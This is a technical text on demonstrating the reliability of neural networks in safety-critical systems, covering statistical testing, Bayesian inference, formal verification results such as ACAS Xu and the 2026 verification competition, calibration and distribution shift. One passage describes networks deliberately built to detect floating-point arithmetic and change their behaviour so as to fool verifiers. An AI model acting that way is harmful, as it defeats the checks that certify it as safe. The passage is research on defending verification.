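If images counted as independent trials, a camera that takes one image per second could complete a test of 2,995 trials in 50 minutes. But haze can hide an intruder throughout an encounter. If the model either succeeds on all nine images of an encounter or fails on all nine, 2,997 images amount to only 333 trials, and a test with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.9% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

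Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list other causes of clustered failures. An early error can corrupt the software's internal state, as when a tracker loses an aircraft and has to find it again, or conditions can grow steadily harder, as in worsening weather. They model the clustering with one extra number, the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. For small p, the number of clean trials required becomes approximately

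n ≈ 3 / [(1 − λ)p]

With p = 10⁻³ and λ = 0.9, that is about 30,000 trials, ten times as many as before. If λ = 1, the first result determines all the others. In that case, a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁴ passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999, as Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

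Counting whole encounters removes most, but not all, of this dependence. A hundred encounters staged on one afternoon share the same light, camera and intruder aircraft, so the team should spread encounters over many days, places and types of aircraft.

### Matching the test to the operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The overall failure rate is an average weighted by those frequencies, so the zero-failure bound applies only if the test encounters are drawn at random from the profile.

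Suppose a car's pedestrian detector misses 0.1% of people on clear days and 2% in fog. If 10% of its use is in fog, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%. On a coast where 40% of its use is in fog, the same detector's miss rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 2% = 0.86%, about three times as high.

Often nobody knows the profile exactly. The National Academies committee therefore wants developers to keep risk (probability multiplied by harm) below the tolerated level across a range of possible profiles. If the share of fog could lie between 10% and 40%, the safety case has to use a miss rate of 0.86%.

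A test that follows the profile also gives little information about rare conditions. Low sun over snow makes up 1% of the aircraft detector's encounters, or about 30 of the 2,995. If the detector has no failures in those 30, the upper limit on its failure rate in that condition is still about 10%.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference expresses that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and combines it with the test results. When failures are rare or absent, the estimate depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can fully justify.

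Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as 90% confidence that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴. It then considers every prior that agrees with the statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim. After a clean run, this worst case puts the 90% exactly at 10⁻⁴ and the remaining 10% just above the limit of 10⁻³, where a bad detector is hardest to expose. For prior confidence θ, goal ε and limit p, the confidence after n clean encounters is

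C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting C to 95% gives the numbers of encounters for the detector. The column for one miss also assumes that no detector can have a miss rate below 10⁻⁶.

| Prior belief that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁴ | Encounters with no miss | Encounters with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| None used (classical bound) | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 90% confidence | 830 | 7,660 |
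| 10% confidence | 5,710 | 12,057 |

Strong prior confidence reduces the testing required by almost three quarters if there are no misses, but a single miss adds more testing than this saves. Under the worst-case prior, a good detector would now be almost perfect, so one miss is strong evidence that this detector is bad.

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers, the classical bound requires 275 million miles without a fatality. The requirement falls to 69 million miles if assessors are already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but rises to 476 million if they are only 10% confident. With a stricter limit and one fatality, the method requires 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion if every failure rate is assumed to be equally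 likely beforehand.

The saving depends on whether the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A vision network on its own has no comparable basis for confidence, so the saving applies mainly to systems with a well-understood backup. The method also cannot support any limit stricter than the goal in the prior statement.

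Salako and Zhao extended the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. Suppose the assessor in the 90% case thinks there is a 5% chance that the detector is worse than the limit and the tests are too closely correlated to show it. Confidence then peaks at about 93% after some 2,200 clean encounters and then falls, so it never reaches 95%. Even a good detector should miss an aircraft eventually, so an extremely long clean run makes it more likely that the tests are too easy or that annotators overlooked the same aircraft as the network. At that point, checking the existing tests is more useful to the team than running more.

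### Estimates from small regions of the input space

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells. They estimate the probability wᵢ that an input in service falls into cell i and the failure probability pᵢ within the cell, and add up the products:

p = Σ wᵢpᵢ

The method estimates each cell's failure probability, pᵢ, by running the classifier on random points in the cell and comparing its answers with the correct label. This works only if every point in a cell has the same correct label, so the cells have to be smaller than the distance between examples of different classes. If a cell contains examples of two classes, the method sets pᵢ to 1. It also assumes that the available data follow the operational profile and that the estimates for different cells are independent.

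Their worked example classifies points on a square and needs 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. A greyscale image tile of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 dimensions, and splitting each one into just two intervals would produce about 10⁷⁸⁹¹³ cells, almost all without data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that scale and the shortage of labelled data remain obstacles.

The method labels an empty cell by a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions, which assumes the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. If a network consistently mistakes white gliders over snow for background, the vote treats "background" as the correct answer and the estimated failure rate is zero. The method would suit the bracket surrogate better, once adapted from labels to stress errors, because the surrogate has only six inputs and the full simulation can supply the right answer in an empty cell. In a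 small enough cell, a proof could replace the random samples, as the next section explains.

### Simulation and importance sampling

Simulation costs little, so a team can simulate far more encounters than it could fly. By 2020, according to Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the self-driving company Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on roads and simulated over 10 billion. If each simulated mile counted as much as a road mile and none involved a fatality, the zero-failure bound would be 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatalities per mile, far below the fatality rate for human drivers.

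Importance sampling makes better use of each run by choosing difficult cases more often than they occur in reality and giving each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [P(x) / Q(x)] over the runs that failed

P(x) is the probability of case x in service and Q(x) is its probability in the simulation. Suppose the intruder is close to the sun in one encounter in a thousand, and the detector misses it in half of those encounters and in no others. The true miss rate is then 5 × 10⁻⁴. In 10,000 runs drawn from P, the team would expect five misses, so the estimate could easily be wrong by half. If the team instead places the intruder near the sun in half the runs, it expects 2,500 misses, each with a weight of P(x)/Q(x) = 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The expected estimate is still 5 × 10⁻⁴, but its typical error falls to about 2%.

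This requires the team to know where failures are likely. Multilevel splitting, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues mention for estimating rare failures within a cell, finds them in stages. It keeps the simulated runs that came closest to failing, varies them and repeats the process. If there are six stages and one run in ten passes each, the failure probability is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. A thousand runs per stage can estimate this probability, whereas ordinary sampling would need millions of runs.

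Both techniques reduce the number of runs needed but do not correct errors in the simulator. Both rely on the simulator producing every important kind of failure and on P(x) being right. An encounter that the simulator cannot produce contributes nothing to the estimate, however often it happens in flight. More runs also do not remove doubt about the test equipment or the procedure for deciding whether an output is correct. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that this had become the main doubt, now that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible.

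### Separate estimates for each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and keep a separate record of successes and failures for each. With r successes and s failures, the estimated success rate and its uncertainty u are

success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2) and u = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting belief, which matters less as data accumulate. If the system assigns an 80% probability to being in fog, the method counts 80% of the observation toward fog and the rest toward the alternatives. It then averages the estimates for all the situations, weighted by how often each occurs. Engineers can keep updating this overall estimate with field data.

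Herd and colleagues tested the method on a network that finds people in road images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The pooled rate describes clear days fairly well but doesn't show the poor result in fog. That result comes from only 22 people, some of whom may have appeared in the same image. Changing the starting belief from pessimistic to optimistic moves the estimate from 22% to 28%, both of which are poor. Combining the separate estimates for each situation gives the same overall rate as pooling, with about 21 times the uncertainty.

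The method assumes that the failure rate is constant within each situation and that the list of situations is complete. Herd and colleagues concede that both assumptions may be false, since people in dark clothes at night may be harder to detect than others and the list cannot include conditions nobody thought of. The method also estimates an average failure rate rather than an upper limit. After 2,995 encounters without a miss, it gives an expected miss rate of 0.033%, but the 95% upper limit from the same data is about 0.1%, and a safety budget written as an upper limit needs the larger figure.

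More situations also require more data. The aircraft detector's domain contains 345 combinations of light, weather, range and background. Demonstrating a miss rate of 10⁻³ separately in each would take more than a million encounters without a miss. The team can reduce that number by merging combinations in which the detector behaves similarly and by setting looser limits for rare ones, as long as the weighted total stays within the budget.

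## Proving properties of a neural network

A test covers only the inputs that someone tried, whereas a formal proof covers every input in a set. It establishes a property of the form

for every input x in the set X, the output f(x) lies in the set Y.

Engineers have to define both sets exactly. For the bracket surrogate, X could be all brackets at least 8 mm thick under loads of at most 2 kilonewtons, and Y all predicted stresses below 300 megapascals (these numbers are also invented). A proof would rule out higher predictions for every bracket in X, including those that fall between the 500 training designs. It would not show that the predictions agree with the full simulation, because the property doesn't involve the simulation.

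The detector is harder to specify because nobody can define the set of all images that contain an aircraft. Engineers instead take one labelled image and let X be the set of images in which each pixel differs from the original by at most a small amount ε. The property to prove, called local robustness, is that the network still finds the aircraft in every image in X. Proofs for 10,000 test images cover only those images and the ones within ε of them.

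### Why the question is decidable but hard

If an analyst fixes which ReLU neurons are on (positive sum) and which are off (output zero), the network reduces to a single linear function of its inputs. Checking a linear function over a region with flat sides is a routine linear programming problem. The number of on–off patterns is finite, so whether a property holds is decidable by checking each pattern in turn. But the number of patterns can double with each neuron, which is also why full MC/DC is intractable for these networks.

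No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for all such networks would also solve a large family of notoriously hard puzzles. One of these puzzles lists clauses such as "a or b or c" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

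1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. A network can add up these results, and the total reaches the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Practical networks are often easier, because many neurons stay on or stay off throughout a small input set and only the others need separate cases.

### A network worked by hand

Consider a network with two neurons,

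y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. It is true because y is the absolute value of x, which is at most 1. Interval arithmetic carries a lower and an upper limit through each step. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is valid but too loose to prove the property. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so it allows x to be 1 for the first neuron and −1 for the second, even though both receive the same x.

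Splitting the input at 0 solves the problem. The second neuron is off for x between 0 and 1, and the first is off for x between −1 and 0. In both cases, y lies between 0 and 1. The two cases cover every input, so y is at most 1, which proves the property.

Modern verifiers use a tighter kind of bound propagation that keeps the connection to x. They enclose each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, so

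y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which gives the exact bound without a split. Lines alone don't always give the exact bound. For example, ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.5) has a maximum of 0.5 on the same range, but the best lines prove only that it is at most 0.75. Splitting the range at x = 0 lets the lines give the exact bound. For negative x, both neurons are off and the output is 0. For positive x, the first neuron equals x and the second is never below the line (x − 0.5)/2, so the output is at most x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

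### Branch and bound

Verifiers automate this combination of bounding and splitting as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample, usually by changing the input step by step in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If the search succeeds, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network.
2. Compute bounds on the output over the whole input set. If they lie inside Y, the property holds.
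3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and repeat for each part. The split either halves the range of one input or treats one neuron as on in one part and off in the other.

Splitting inputs works well for a network with few inputs, such as the six-input surrogate. An image has too many pixels for this, so verifiers split neurons instead. Each level of splitting can double the number of parts, and many attempts run out of time before showing whether the property holds.

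Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that the best tools all follow this scheme on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, much as the example above used a lower line with a different slope after the split.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

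ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers precalculated the best advice for each kind of encounter and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics. Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table. An early prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous pieces of advice and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks needed less than 3 megabytes.

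Each network has 300 ReLU neurons and five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn.

The developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice between the simulated points. Katz and colleagues wrote the Reluplex program to look for such cases. It extends the standard algorithm for linear programming by letting a neuron's output temporarily disagree with its input. The program repairs these disagreements one at a time and splits a neuron into its two cases only after five repairs. Its main results were:

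| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
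| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. The last violation was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it.

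The 41 proofs in the second row took about 110 hours, or 2.7 hours per network. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the limit of 116 seconds per question, and the winner took about two seconds on many of them.

### Collisions despite proved properties

All of these properties concern a single run of one network. The proof guarantees that the network will command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead, but not that the turn comes early enough or that the advice one second later won't reverse it. To establish these last two points, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, which includes the motion of the aircraft and feeds each new position back into the networks.

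Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such an analysis under generous assumptions: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They defined a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation, and divided all such situations into about 1.27 million groups. For each group they calculated backwards, second by second, which earlier states could have led to it. To find the networks' advice for each state, they rounded the state to a grid point and ran the networks on that point. When a chain of states led back to an intruder beyond the system's range of 10 nautical miles, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

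Bak and Tran usually found a collision within a minute. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. In another, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder behind it when the system turns it back into the intruder's path. In a third, which lasts 159 seconds, the numerical value of the direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees a few seconds before the collision, and the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause. A property that covers a small region on one side of the jump would not reveal the problem.

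Random simulation rarely finds these cases. For encounters in which the aircraft start at different altitudes, Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million simulations and found an average of 0.07 collisions per batch, so most batches must have had none. Both methods are useful here, because a statistical test would correctly give a very low failure rate for that mix of encounters, while the backward analysis shows that failures exist and what causes them. The collisions don't show that compression caused the failures, because the analysis covered only the networks, and the original table may have the same weaknesses.

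Bak and Tran did prove safety in a narrower domain. Under their assumptions, no near mid-air collision is possible if the unmanned aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 590 to 710 knots) and the system rounds its inputs to the grid. The proof involved checking 3.7 million cases, which took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, the original networks allowed a collision.

A system can fail even when its neural network satisfies every property specified for it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) that verified properties of a model provide practical assurance only if engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

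One way to make this connection is to build the equations of motion into the network before verifying it. A benchmark in the 2026 competition does this for control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier has to show that every state marked as safe satisfies the safety limits and leads to another state marked as safe. A system that starts in one of these states will then stay within the limits for any number of steps, as long as the equations of motion are right. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six.

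### The 2026 verification competition

Thirteen tools took part in the competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner solved 3,164 of them (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This percentage depends heavily on small networks, since almost a third of the problems came from sentence filters with 4,000 weights each. A selection of benchmarks shows the range:

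| Task | Weights | Inputs | Problems | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 62 |
| Small photographs, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 |
| Small photographs, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 36 |
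| Large photographs, VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 |

A network's number of weights is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner solved every problem for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but only 62% of the problems for vision transformers a thousand times smaller. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, contain more kinds of curved functions, and straight lines enclose these less tightly. For the traffic-sign networks, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property.

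Developers can make verification easier by training for it, but the network then loses accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe classifiers trained for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2 of the 255 steps in each colour value, classified 83.5% of the unaltered test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 66.0% against such changes. A network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps classified only 57.2% correctly, which would be too inaccurate for detecting aircraft, and the verifier could certify 35.5%.

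### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are programs and can contain bugs. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. The organizers recorded at least one incorrect result for eight of the 13 tools:

| Tool | Incorrect results |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples, so it overstates the number of false proofs. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out. SobolBox can be unsound by design, because it estimates the range of outputs from samples. The winner's single error occurred on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The winner's developers had proposed that benchmark themselves. Vibecheck came second and had no incorrect results. Two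 researchers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

A lack of known errors doesn't prove that a tool is sound either, because the organizers can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they already know the answer. ACT, for instance, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave incorrect results on two other benchmarks, so its 77 extra proofs need another check before anyone relies on them.

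Requiring each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check would be a better safeguard, and Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Until then, engineers who use a proof as safety evidence should at least repeat the proof with a second tool that shares no code with the first.

### Comparison with current perception models

The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception models. It cited the 2023 competition and gave TinyImageNet networks and VGG16 as examples of the difficulty. Both examples are now out of date, since the winner solved 89% of the TinyImageNet problems and all the VGG16 problems. There were only 18 VGG16 problems, though, and some change just one pixel.

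The judgement still holds for detectors like the one in this example. The competition includes a version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and the winner solved 66 of its 72 problems. To make this possible, the benchmark's designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. A single tile of the aircraft detector has 97 times as many pixels, and the camera image has more than 4,000 times as many. The competition's vision transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of images correctly. Zheng and colleagues still report severe problems of scale and specification for large models, and they recommend concentrating proofs on smaller components whose correct behaviour engineers can define.

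### Pixel changes, fog and wear

Even if a verifier could handle the full detector, it would still need to prove a property that matters in flight. Local robustness covers small, independent changes to each pixel, such as those made by an attacker or faint sensor noise, but it doesn't cover fog, which changes all pixels together and by much more.

A simple model of haze mixes each pixel with white:

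hazy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × 255

Here t is the share of light that gets through. Suppose an aircraft has a brightness of 100 against a sky of 200. With t = 0.6, the aircraft brightens to 162 and the sky to 222, so the aircraft is fainter but still visible. To include this image, X must let each pixel change by up to 62 steps. But X then also contains an image in which the aircraft is invisible because it and the sky both have a brightness of 150. No network could find the aircraft in that image, so the property is false. If each pixel can change by at most one step, as in the vision-transformer benchmark, X excludes even haze that blocks only 1% of the light.

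The solution is to make t the input. The haze formula becomes an extra layer in front of the network, and the verifier has to check only the values of t from 0.6 to 1. This reduces the number of inputs from 262,144 to one. The proof then covers only haze that follows the formula. Real haze hides distant objects more than near ones, so a formula with the same t everywhere would misrepresent a distant aircraft above nearby trees.

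For changes that nobody can write as a formula, the National Academies committee suggests training a generative model, a network that produces altered images from a few numbers. Two competition benchmarks use such models. In one, the model slants handwritten digits. In the other, it generates the view from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, given the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. The winner solved all 72 problems in the first benchmark and all 60 in the second. A proof that relies on a generative model covers only the images that model can produce, so engineers have to check the model against real images, as they would a simulator.

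The physical changes that a proof covers can also be too small to matter in practice. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by about 10 micrometres or turns by 0.00025 degrees, far less than vibration would move a camera on an aircraft. Existing methods are better suited to some kinds of wear. A dead pixel changes one input, and a drifting sensor can be represented as a range around its reading. The benchmark for aircraft parts lets between two and 16 readings vary by 5% to 40%. Dust or scratches on a lens blur whole regions and, like haze, need their own model. A later section covers how to measure the effect of such shifts on accuracy.

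### From the proved network to the deployed one

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over exact real numbers. The deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which the computer rounds after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because the computer cannot store 100,000,001 exactly. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. Two processors that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore produce different outputs from the same weights.

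These differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output lies close to its limit. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images that use these differences to fool a verified network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

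Such networks are built as deliberate sabotage, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The result matters most to a buyer who receives a network and its proof from a supplier. For an honestly trained network, engineers can prove a slightly tighter limit than the one they need. If they can show that rounding on the target processor never shifts the output by more than 0.01, proving a limit of 1.49 lets them claim 1.5.

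The competition has the same difficulty with counterexamples. Its organizers rerun each one on a fixed version of the software and accept output errors of up to 0.0001 without penalty. They acknowledge that borderline cases could give different results on another system. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic and regularly checked the accumulated rounding error, but Katz and colleagues state that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

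Compression causes larger differences. To save memory, engineers often store weights as 8-bit integers, which allow only 256 values. If the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5, rounding changes each by up to 0.002. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the errors could add up to almost 2. They normally mostly cancel, but engineers cannot assume this in a proof. A property proved for the original network therefore may not hold for the compressed one, so engineers have to verify the compressed network or prove a limit on how much the two networks' outputs differ.

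The competition's new file format can describe several networks in one property, so the second option can be written in a standard form. The verifier then has to analyse both networks at once, which about doubles the number of neurons. When Katz and colleagues tried a similar comparison with two copies of one network, they succeeded only for small networks. Verifying the compressed network directly has another advantage if it uses only integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows.

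Bak and Tran's rounding method avoids the problem for networks with few inputs. If the deployed system rounds its inputs to a grid, engineers can run the compiled network on the target processor for every grid point and record its outputs, so they don't need to assume anything about the arithmetic. This is feasible for the surrogate, where six inputs with 20 values each give 64 million grid points, but not for the detector, where even two values per pixel would give far too many.

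## Measuring uncertainty and handling distribution shift

A failure rate describes a model's performance over many inputs, so an engineer can't use it to determine how far one bracket's true stress could lie from the surrogate's prediction. For that, the model has to give an uncertainty with each output, and engineers need to check that the uncertainty is right and stays right when conditions change. All numbers below are invented except those for weather forecasts and those from named studies.

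### Noise in the world and ignorance in the model

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the world or the measurement. An aircraft 3 km away in haze may fill one grey pixel, and more training won't help a model tell whether that pixel is an aircraft or a speck of dust, though a longer lens might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, such as when its training images contain no white gliders over snow. Adding such images to the training set reduces this uncertainty.

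The surrogate's uncertainty is almost entirely epistemic, because the simulation gives the same stress each time it runs on the same bracket. An engineer can therefore reduce it by running more simulations. If most of the detector's uncertainty is aleatoric, spending money on more training images would do little to reduce it.

### Calibration

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is right. Suppose the detector assigns a probability of 90% to each of 1,000 boxes, and 700 of them contain an aircraft. Then the detector is overconfident, and a tracker that relies on the 90% will accept too many false boxes.

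Engineers can correct miscalibrated probabilities without retraining the network. The network computes a raw score z and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a score of 2.2 becomes 90%. Platt scaling replaces z with az + b, where a and b are fitted to held-out results. With a = 0.385 and b = 0, the same score becomes 70%. For classifiers with many classes, temperature scaling similarly adjusts the probabilities by dividing all the raw scores by one constant. The National Academies committee notes that these corrections need very little data because they have so few parameters.

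The committee also wants engineers to calibrate models for the conditions after deployment, which is easy only if the correct answers are available soon after the predictions. A self-driving car can compare its prediction of a pedestrian's path with the real path a few seconds later, but when an aircraft's system fails to detect a glider, there is usually no later data that reveals the error.

A model can be well calibrated and still have no skill. If 2% of image tiles contain an aircraft, a detector that gives every tile a probability of 2% is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding aircraft.

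### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

A deep ensemble is a set of networks that engineers train on the same task from different random starting weights. Where the data determine the answer, the networks tend to agree, and elsewhere they tend to differ. If each network also estimates the noise in its output, the total variance is

total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the predictions.

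The second term estimates the epistemic part. Suppose five surrogate networks predict 284, 288, 290, 292 and 296 megapascals for the bracket that won the search. The mean is 290 and the standard deviation is 4. The full simulation gives 330, ten standard deviations above the mean. All five networks were trained on the same 500 brackets and can share the same gap, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

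A Gaussian process makes uncertainty depend directly on the distance to the training data. It assumes that the unknown function varies smoothly, so that nearby inputs have similar outputs. In the simplest case, with one noise-free training example at distance d, the standard deviation is

s = σ √(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²))

Here σ is the uncertainty far from any data and ℓ is the distance over which outputs stay similar. With σ = 50 megapascals and ℓ = 2 mm of wall thickness, s is 0 at the training example and rises to 12 megapascals at a distance of 0.5 mm, 40 at 2 mm and 50 at 6 mm.

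Once σ and ℓ are fixed, the uncertainty depends only on where the training brackets lie, not on the stresses found there. If thin brackets suddenly start to buckle, the stress changes much faster than ℓ implies and the intervals will be too narrow. Exact calculations are quick for 500 brackets, but the work grows with the cube of the number of examples, so 50,000 brackets would take a million times as much.

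### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage, meaning the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. The split version works as follows for the surrogate:

1. Train the surrogate and freeze it.
2. Run the full simulation on 99 new brackets and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
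4. For coverage of 1 − α with n errors, take the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 90% coverage, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so take the 90th smallest error.
5. Use that error as the half-width of every interval. If it is 14 megapascals, a prediction of 250 becomes 236 to 264.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the model, although a poor model produces wide intervals.

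The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, the coverage from any one set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 85% would not be surprising. Raising coverage to 99.9% would require at least 999 calibration errors, which would take about 250 days to produce at six hours per simulation.

Exchangeability fails when conditions change. Suppose the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 90% interval has a half-width of about 0.9. If a shift doubles all errors, they range from 0 to 2, and only 0.9/2 = 45% fall within the interval, although the system still reports 90% coverage.

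The search for the lightest bracket also breaks exchangeability, even if the 100,000 candidates come from the same distribution as the calibration brackets. The search tends to select brackets whose stresses are underestimated, so the selected bracket's error is not typical.

### Average coverage

Intervals can meet their target for average coverage and still miss the true value most of the time in some conditions. For example, if coverage is 94% in 95% of cases and 14% in the other 5%, the average is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%.

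Engineers can calibrate each condition separately, so that thin brackets get their own half-width. For 90% coverage, each condition needs at least nine calibration errors, and many more for a stable result. The 345 combinations in the detector's operational design domain would need at least 3,105 in total. The system also has to identify which condition applies when it makes the prediction. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input with intervals of useful width unless engineers make further assumptions about the data.

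### Kinds of shift

Repairs depend on what has changed:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right output for a given input | A new camera sensor produces grainier images |
| Label shift | How often each answer occurs | What the inputs look like for a given answer | An ice detector moves to a colder climate |
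| Concept shift | The right output for a given input | Possibly everything visible in the inputs | A pump bearing wears |

Grain from the new sensor doesn't change whether a picture shows an aircraft, but the network may have been trained on few grainy pictures.

The probability that the ice detector's alarm is correct depends on how often ice forms. Suppose the detector monitors the vibration of a wind turbine's blades, catches 90% of icing and raises a false alarm in 5% of ice-free hours. Where ice forms in 1% of hours, an alarm is correct 0.009/(0.009 + 0.0495) = 15% of the time. At a site where ice forms in 20% of hours, it is correct 82% of the time. The detection and false-alarm rates are the same at both sites, but any probability that engineers calibrated at the first would be wrong at the second.

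Suppose a model estimates a pump's flow from its motor's current. A healthy pump delivers 50 litres a minute at 10 amperes. As the bearing wears, friction takes more of the power and the flow at 10 amperes drops to 42. The input is the same as for a healthy pump, so engineers can discover the error only by measuring the flow.

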